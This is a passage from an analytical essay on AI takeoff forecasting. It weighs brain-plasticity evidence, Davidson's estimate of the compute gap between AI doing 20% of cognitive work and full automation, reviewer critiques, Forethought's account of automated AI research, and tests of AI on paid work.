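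In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) accept these results but reject the idea that cortex can take on any function. The ferrets only had to detect a light, which doesn't require the new sensitivity to angles. Auditory and visual cortex also have similar basic circuits, so the auditory cortex may have applied its usual operations to a new kind of signal. Nobody knows whether the experiment would have worked if the fibers had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which has a different structure.

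In another example, brain scans show that blind people's visual cortex is active when they read braille. In one experiment, researchers disrupted this area with magnetic pulses, and the readers made twice as many errors. This suggests that the visual cortex had taken over some of the processing of touch.

Makin and Krakauer point out that pulses to the visual cortex disrupted reading more than pulses to the area that handles touch from the reading hand, which would be strange if the visual cortex were only helping with touch. A later experiment found that pulses to the visual cortex also interfered with understanding words, so the reading errors may have had little to do with touch. The effect of a pulse can also spread to other areas. Later studies found most of the unusual activity in higher visual areas, some of which may respond to touch in sighted people too.

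Strokes around the time of birth are a harder test, because a very young brain should be the most adaptable. Most babies who have them develop lifelong disabilities. Some children recover normal language after damage to the left side of the brain, but they use matching areas on the right that are also involved in language in healthy people. Makin and Krakauer conclude that a genetic blueprint constrains what each area can do throughout life.

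These findings are evidence against a completely uniform cortex, but they are compatible with a few learning procedures that work on many kinds of input. Zador, who argues that much is inherited, also thinks that much of the cortex may repeat one basic circuit with minor variations. If so, AI developers would need to find fewer designs than the number of human skills suggests. Accountants and nurses also have the same brain areas, so each area could be quite specialized and one person could still learn either job.

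### Manual jobs and desk jobs

If people inherit more of their ability to see and move than of their ability to think abstractly, then an AI without that inheritance should learn many desk jobs more easily than manual ones. Zador quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and thought it seemed difficult only because it was so new. In 2019 Zador wrote that AI could not match a four-year-old in language or reasoning. Language models have since done so without anything like human skill in handling objects.

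Patel says a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while AI trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended work with one. The person's success shows that the arm is good enough for at least some of that work. The AI lacks the ability to see what is happening and decide how to move, which Davidson's scale counts as cognitive work. Sutskever says robots can become dexterous with a huge amount of simulated practice, but training one to learn a new skill in the real world as quickly as a person seems far out of reach.

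The extra computation for manual work depends mostly on whether the AI can reuse what it learns about movement. Suppose that making up for the inherited abilities it lacks takes 100 times the computation of a human upbringing, and that half of the 900 occupations are manual jobs that need those abilities. Learning them once for all the manual jobs would raise the earlier total of 70 upbringings to 170, or 2.2 OOMs, while learning them again for each of the 450 jobs would raise it to about 45,000, or 4.7 OOMs. The lower figure is more plausible for an AI with one kind of robot body, because people use the same hands, eyes and sense of balance in all these jobs. Robots with very different bodies might be able to reuse less of what they learn.

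Many desk jobs also draw on inherited abilities. A manager has to notice that a colleague is upset, and a lawyer has to sense when a negotiation is going badly. AI can learn some of this from written conversations, which are far more plentiful than records of how hard a plumber grips a pipe.

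## What a general learner implies for the step from 20% to full automation

Even if a general learner could pick up both desk jobs and manual jobs with little extra computation, the effective FLOP gap could still be wide. The gap starts at AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, and developers might be able to train that AI with far less computation than training a general learner would require.

### Computation before and after the learner exists

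If developers reach full automation by building a general learner, the gap depends on three quantities:

- S is the effective compute it takes to train AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks.
- L is the effective compute it takes to make a general learner (no longer the loss in the formula for language models).
- J is the factor by which teaching the remaining jobs multiplies that total. It was about 70 in the calculation for 900 occupations with no transfer.

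gap in OOMs = log10(L ÷ S) + log10(J)

The human example is evidence about J, because an adult can learn an occupation with little further training. It is not evidence about S, which has no human counterpart. No one acquires a fifth of the economy's skills without first becoming a general learner, but a machine can translate contracts or check invoices without being able to learn anything else.

Suppose that L is 10^36 FLOP, the figure Davidson uses for AI that can do all cognitive tasks. The gap then varies a great deal with S:

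| Situation | S | J | log10(L ÷ S) | log10(J) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI reaches 20% early, and the learner then picks up other jobs for almost nothing | 10^32 | About 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 OOMs |
| AI has to learn on the job before it is useful enough to reach 20% | 10^35 | About 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 OOM |
| Narrow AI reaches 20% early, and the learner needs separate training for every job | 10^32 | 70 | 4 | 1.8 | 5.8 OOMs |

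With S at 10^32 and J near 1, premise 4 is true, yet the gap is as wide as Davidson's best guess. Arguing from the human example to a narrow gap therefore requires a separate reason to think that S is close to L. One possible reason is that an assistant that forgets every correction may need more supervision than it is worth. Employers would then have little use for AI in most jobs until it could learn a firm's customers, files and habits, and by then it would nearly be a general learner.

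In the extreme case, only a general learner can reach 20% automation, and it must first learn some jobs. If there are 900 equally valuable occupations and learning one doesn't help with another, learning 180 of them brings the total computation to about 15 times that of the upbringing, and learning all 900 brings it to about 70 times. The gap is a factor of 4.7, or 0.7 OOMs. A developer would probably start with the occupations that have the highest total pay. If 50 of them accounted for a fifth of all pay, the gap would be 1.2 OOMs.

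J may matter even less than these figures suggest, because Davidson's model tracks the effective compute in the largest single training run. A developer who trains 900 copies separately uses 70 times the computation in total, but each copy's training is less than a tenth as large as the run that made the learner, so the developer needs more chips or more time but not a larger run.

Developers might also automate everything without a general learner. Let M be the effective compute it takes to train a collection of narrow systems that can do all cognitive tasks between them. If developers take whichever route needs less:

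gap in OOMs = log10(the smaller of L × J and M) − log10(S)

If M is 10^34 and S is 10^32, the gap is 2 OOMs, regardless of how easily a general learner could have picked up the same jobs. The learner only puts an upper limit on the gap. If L × J is 10^36, with the same S, the gap can't exceed 4 OOMs, however much computation the narrow systems would have taken.

M could easily be larger than L × J. Some jobs keep producing problems nobody has seen before, so narrow systems might do 90% of cognitive work and then need new training for each new problem. Even if narrow systems reach full automation first, Davidson expects in the *Takeoff speeds report* that a single system better than people at nearly everything will follow very soon afterwards.

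### Davidson's evidence from 2023

Davidson used eight kinds of evidence, each weighted from 1 to 5, to estimate the whole distance from 20% to 100%. The evidence therefore doesn't separate S from L. Much of it dates from 2022, so it helps explain how he arrived at 4 OOMs but is of little use for judging current systems.

| Evidence | What Davidson concluded about the gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|
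| Computation needed for AI that does everything | Sets an upper limit | 5 |
| Limits of existing AI | The 20% mark is well beyond AI of 2022, which lowers the upper limit | 3 |
| Horizon length | More than 5 OOMs | 2 |
| Differences in training compute between fields | More than 3 OOMs, best guess 5, and 8 is plausible | 4 |
| Improvement with training compute within one field | More than 4 OOMs, best guess 5 | 3 |
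| Brain size and ability in animals | Best guess 3 OOMs, and 1 is plausible | 2 |
| Brain size and ability in people | Best guess 2 to 3 OOMs, and 0.5 is plausible | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Smaller than the other evidence suggests | 4 |

Horizon length is roughly how much experience an AI needs before its developers can tell whether a change has improved it. They might judge an answer to a question after a few seconds of the AI's work, but a business plan only after months. Going from ten seconds to a month is a factor of about 260,000, or 5.4 orders of magnitude. This evidence comes closest to the difference between S and L, since learning a job can take months. Davidson gave it a low weight because he wasn't sure the concept was useful, or that AI at 20% and AI at full automation would have very different horizons.

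Davidson estimated the differences between fields from Lukas Finnveden's projections of how GPT-style models would improve on a set of language tests. In these projections, reaching 90% on the hardest test took 4 to 5 OOMs more training compute than reaching it on the easiest. Davidson reduced this to about 3 OOMs, partly because training methods had improved, then added 2 because paid work is much more varied than language tests. He also compared AlphaStar with GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model. The two had similar numbers of parameters, but AlphaStar took about 20,000 times as much compute to train. If some jobs need AlphaStar's kind of training and others only GPT-1's, the gap could be more than 4 OOMs.

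Within a single field, AI can cross the human range with much less extra compute. Each doubling of the computation used to train AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added 300 to 700 points on the Elo scale of playing strength. An intermediate amateur is about 2,800 points below the world's best player, so crossing that gap takes 4 to 9 doublings, or 1 to 3 OOMs. The gap between just below professional level and the best in the world is less than half as wide. Davidson's higher estimate from single-field evidence is based on language models. He thought going from 20% to 100% of language tasks might take two more improvements as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which took about 2.5 OOMs.

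The evidence from human brains leads to a narrower gap. Davidson concluded from several studies that a brain 10% larger might add 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase in size is the same as about 24 successive increases of 10%:

ln 10 ÷ ln 1.1 ≈ 24

24 × 4.5 ≈ 110 IQ points

A tenfold difference in brain size corresponds to the difference between an IQ of 45 and one of 155, which Davidson thought would be enough to go from performing less than 20% of tasks to performing nearly all of them. If a model's training data grows in proportion to its size, making the model ten times larger takes 100 times the training compute, or 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs). But people with larger brains don't live through more experience, and if training data stayed the same, compute would rise only tenfold, or 1 OOM. Davidson raised his best guess to 2 to 3 OOMs because the comparison ignores tasks at which computers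 are unusually strong.

Davidson published no formula for combining the evidence. If "more than 5" counts as 5 and "2 to 3" as 2.5, the weighted average of the five numerical estimates is 4.2 OOMs, close to the guess he settled on. His guess also depended on how hard full automation is. He would expect a gap of 2 to 3 OOMs if full automation took only 10^30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and 5 to 6 OOMs if it took 10^38 or more.

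#### Jobs that AI can't do in part

Automating only part of a job is difficult, which raises S and so narrows the gap. In Davidson's toy model, employers have no use for AI until it can do 80 of the 90 small tasks in a job, by which point only about 11 of the 100 tasks remain. If the computation needed for the 100 tasks were spread evenly over 8 orders of magnitude (OOMs), the last 11 tasks would span about 0.9 OOMs. If employers could instead use an AI that did 45 of a job's 90 tasks, useful automation would begin at about 50 of the 100, and the remaining half would span 4 OOMs.

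How much of a job AI must be able to do depends on how much time employers have to reorganize work. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) says that companies usually restructure their work around a new technology, but that this typically takes decades. If AI goes from 20% to 100% automation in a few years, they won't have time. This reasoning is partly circular, because a short transition makes partial automation harder, which narrows the gap in ability between 20% and full automation and shortens the transition further. Conversely, if something else slowed AI down, employers would have longer to reorganize, so AI could reach 20% with less ability.

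Davidson's post also describes how S could be far below L. Most people in 1700 worked in agriculture, and machines may since have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did then, using methods that were far from able to do all of them. AI might do 20% of the cognitive work of 2020 in the same way, by using large amounts of data, perfect recall and the ability to work without rest.

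### Why brain comparisons may set only a lower limit

Davidson invited outside experts to review his work. One of them, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, called the evidence for the size of the gap a serious weakness. The review is unsigned, but David Schneider-Joseph probably wrote it. It suggests using a map by the roboticist Hans Moravec that shows AI as a rising tide, and Davidson credits Schneider-Joseph with that suggestion.

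In the reviewer's version of the map, each area of land represents a kind of cognitive work. A larger area means a bigger market, and higher ground means work that is harder for AI relative to people, with height measured in orders of magnitude of training compute. As AI improves, the water rises and covers more land. The reviewer defined the gap as the height difference between the highest and lowest points. This is somewhat wider than Davidson's gap, which starts when the water already covers 20% of the land.

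Comparing brains of different sizes can't show how much more compute AI needs for some tasks than for others. The comparison measures how tasks differ in difficulty for people, and some tasks that are easy for people are very hard for machines. Suppose that, judging by people's abilities, the most demanding jobs take 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more compute than the least demanding. Suppose also that some tasks take a machine up to 4 OOMs more for reasons unrelated to how hard people find them. A task at the top of both ranges would then take 6 OOMs more compute than one at the bottom of both.

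For this reason the reviewer considered the brain estimates to be lower limits, possibly very loose ones, which makes it a mistake to average them with higher estimates. If one piece of evidence implies a gap of at least 2 OOMs and another implies at least 4, the gap is at least 4, and an average of 3 is too low. The reviewer wanted much more weight on differences between fields, and thought AlphaStar's extra computation might add to the differences among language tasks. The gap between the easiest language task and the hardest task that needs AlphaStar's kind of training could then be more than 8 OOMs.

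In *Davidson on takeoff speeds* (2023), Scott Alexander, who blogs about AI forecasting, notes that people of low ability can perhaps do 20% of jobs. Their brains differ from those of very able people by less than one order of magnitude, which suggests a very narrow gap between 20% and full automation. But AI could already write coherent, correctly spelled essays, which many of those people could not, so it was not following the same path from low to high ability.

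The reviewer similarly argued that a scaled-up chimpanzee brain might overtake people at nearly everything within about a doubling in size, because chimpanzee and human brains have much the same design. AI has a different design, so it will probably become useful in many fields before it overtakes people in all of them. The reviewer accepted that this argument wasn't conclusive, because an AI that was far better than people in enough fields might use those strengths to make up for its weaknesses, as people use ingenuity to make up for being slower than cheetahs.

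The objection also applies to the argument from occupations. People can learn any job with fairly brief training, which shows that jobs are nearly equal in difficulty for someone who has already grown up with a human brain. The same would be true for an AI learner with human strengths and weaknesses. If developers build one with other strengths, some jobs may still be hard to automate, and J would be larger than the human example suggests.

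The reviewer thought Davidson might have underestimated the gap but did not expect slow progress. They thought a new algorithmic idea might take AI "past the finish line this decade" in a way that Davidson's model couldn't represent.

### AI that first automates AI research

Forethought's 2026 essay on data bottlenecks, which Davidson also wrote, describes how AI might find such an idea. Developers first scale up existing methods until AI matches people at AI research. AI then improves its own algorithms very quickly inside a data centre, in what Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion. It finds an algorithm that learns from as little experience as a person does. In the last phase, AI learns thousands of occupations from data about each one.

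The AI that starts this process doesn't have to be a general learner. Forethought places the start at the point when a company would make as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. It expects those systems to be more numerous, faster and more knowledgeable than the researchers, but to need more data to learn a skill and to be worse at applying it in new situations.

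There are good reasons to expect AI research to be one of the earlier kinds of work that AI automates. Davidson's reviewer noted that programs can often check code, which provides nearly unlimited training data, and that researchers have many tests for measuring progress. The work is also done almost entirely on computers. But it requires deep understanding and creativity, and the success rates of OpenAI's agents varied widely between different kinds of research work.

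Forethought describes several ways in which AI could then learn from less real-world data:

- Better training algorithms could learn more from each example. Forethought is unsure whether this alone would match people.
- A model could learn much more from its prompt than it does now. Forethought thinks the model would need to store thoughts there in a richer form than words.
- AI could generate its own practice material from a small amount of real data.
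- AI researchers could search for a completely new approach.

Forethought suggests that AI companies develop a method on coding and mathematics, then test whether it also works for learning computer games, specialist accounting software and old government IT systems. This would be a much better test than success in a single field, but all of these tasks are done on a computer, so it wouldn't show how well the method would work for nursing or plumbing.

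This route doesn't necessarily narrow the effective FLOP gap. A gap of 4 OOMs in effective compute is still 4 OOMs if AI crosses it by making algorithms 10,000 times as efficient. At Ho's best guess of a tenfold improvement a year, this would take four years. Forethought expects automated research to fit many years of progress into one, so AI could cross the gap much faster and with few new chips. A completely new kind of algorithm would also be hard to measure in effective FLOP, because Davidson's 2023 framework assumes that developers improve and scale up existing approaches.

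AI could discover the learner while it can still do less than 20% of cognitive work. Forethought says that AI may improve much more slowly at unrelated economic tasks during the software intelligence explosion, because its training will concentrate on research and leave out the details of most jobs. The learner could then go from less than 20% of cognitive work to most of it in about a year, and the gap would be roughly 1 OOM, as in the case where only a learner can reach 20%. In 2023, Davidson instead guessed that AI at the 20% mark would do 20% to 40% of the cognitive work in AI research and speed that research up by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8.

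#### What Forethought concedes about data

Forethought thinks a lack of data could significantly delay the first phase. Developers have plenty of code to train on but few records of how good researchers decide what to try. If training on one kind of research task continues to help little with others, developers may have to create training data for most parts of the research process.

A second difficulty arises once AI makes discoveries. Current models understand the Transformer well because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. If AI invents something equally important, there will be no such material, and an AI that learns slowly won't master the invention from a few write-ups. It could fall behind human researchers at using its own discoveries. Forethought expects AI to overcome this by generating many examples, which takes time and computation.

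Data quality may also become harder to improve. Developers can now pay experts to demonstrate their work, but no expert can demonstrate superhuman work. AI would have to produce those examples itself, perhaps by thinking for a long time about each one. Forethought expects these difficulties to slow progress without stopping it, and would be surprised if they more than doubled the length of the software intelligence explosion.

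A shortage of computation could be more serious. Some new algorithms work better in larger training runs, and the size of those runs would grow only slowly during a software intelligence explosion. Forethought says that algorithms might improve half as fast if training compute stopped growing, and that this could very plausibly prevent progress from accelerating. Davidson estimated in 2023, from weak data, that each doubling of total research spending had produced about 1.25 doublings in efficiency. Halving that number gives about 0.6, and in a simple model where more efficient algorithms let the same chips do proportionally more research, progress accelerates only if the number is above 1.

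#### Replies from sceptics

Trent Kannegieter, who reviewed Davidson's 2023 report, had doubts about training AI on AI-generated data. In an exchange with Davidson under *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, he said that each artificial example must represent the real world faithfully, and that the examples as a whole must occur in realistic proportions. For instance, every simulated customer might sound convincing, but far too few of them might be confused or dishonest. An AI trained on that simulation would do well in testing and then struggle at work.

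Forethought would reply that its learner needs only as much real experience as a person does, so a company could correct such errors with a few months of recordings. This is reasonable if the learner already exists, but less convincing for the earlier phases, when AI still needs large amounts of data and has to generate much of it.

Companies may also refuse the data deals that Forethought expects AI companies to offer. Forethought accepts that chief executives may want to keep running their own businesses, hold out for more money, or distrust an AI company's promises. But it thinks competition would wear down this resistance, because firms that refused would face rivals that had already automated. This seems more likely in retail than in hospitals or government offices, which face less competition and stricter rules about records. Forethought limits its guess of a year to competitive industries,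 so the guess isn't a forecast for all cognitive work.

### Tests of AI on paid work

It is unclear whether AI has already reached the 20% mark. In 2023 Davidson thought that AI could readily perform less than 1% of cognitive tasks, while Alexander wrote that it might already be able to do 20% of jobs. Researchers have since built tests from real paid work, but the scores don't measure AI's share of the economy.

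In September 2025, OpenAI introduced GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals compared an AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the expert in just under half of the comparisons. A month later, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 paid projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as architecture, video and game design. The best AI agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them.

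AI has improved so much since 2025 that neither score describes current systems. But the two tests appeared within weeks of each other and tested AI systems of the same generation, so most of the difference must come from the choice of tasks and how success was judged. GDPval's tasks took an expert about seven hours on average and came with clear instructions and the necessary files. The freelance projects took about 29 hours on average, and many required drawings, sound or video.

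To turn a score into a share of cognitive work, researchers would have to know how much people earn from tasks like those in the test. Suppose a test covers occupations that receive 25% of all pay, and people in them earn 40% of their pay from the kinds of task it includes. If an AI could readily perform 80% of those tasks, its share would be:

0.25 × 0.40 × 0.80 = 8%

The AI might also be able to do some of the work that the test leaves out, so 8% is a minimum. The rest of the work probably includes tasks that are hard to test, such as finding out what a client really wants or noticing a colleague's mistake.

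A test score also doesn't show whether using the AI would be profitable, which is part of Davidson's definition. Suppose an AI succeeds at half of a set of seven-hour tasks, and a worker spends half an hour checking each result and redoes the failures. The worker then averages four hours per task instead of seven, so the AI is useful even though it often fails. If checking took four hours, the average would be seven and a half, and the employer would do better without the AI.

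Davidson's choice of 2020 weights also matters. His reviewer pointed out that work such as translation may already have had an artificially low value by then, because machines had made it so cheap, and suggested trying weights from 2000 or 2010. With those weights, AI would probably appear to have automated more of the economy.

Davidson knew of no straightforward way to measure the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. A better estimate than current tests provide would need a random sample of paid tasks, weighted by earnings and including the cognitive part of manual work. Researchers would then have to try AI on each task in a real workplace, with up to a year to set it up.

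Such an estimate would also help show how far apart S and L are. Current AI is not a general learner, since it gains much less from experience than a person does. If it can already do 20% of cognitive work, S is smaller than L, and the gap includes all the effective compute needed to get from today's systems to a general learner. If it is well short of 20%, S could be close to L, and AI might reach 20% only shortly before it could learn nearly everything else.
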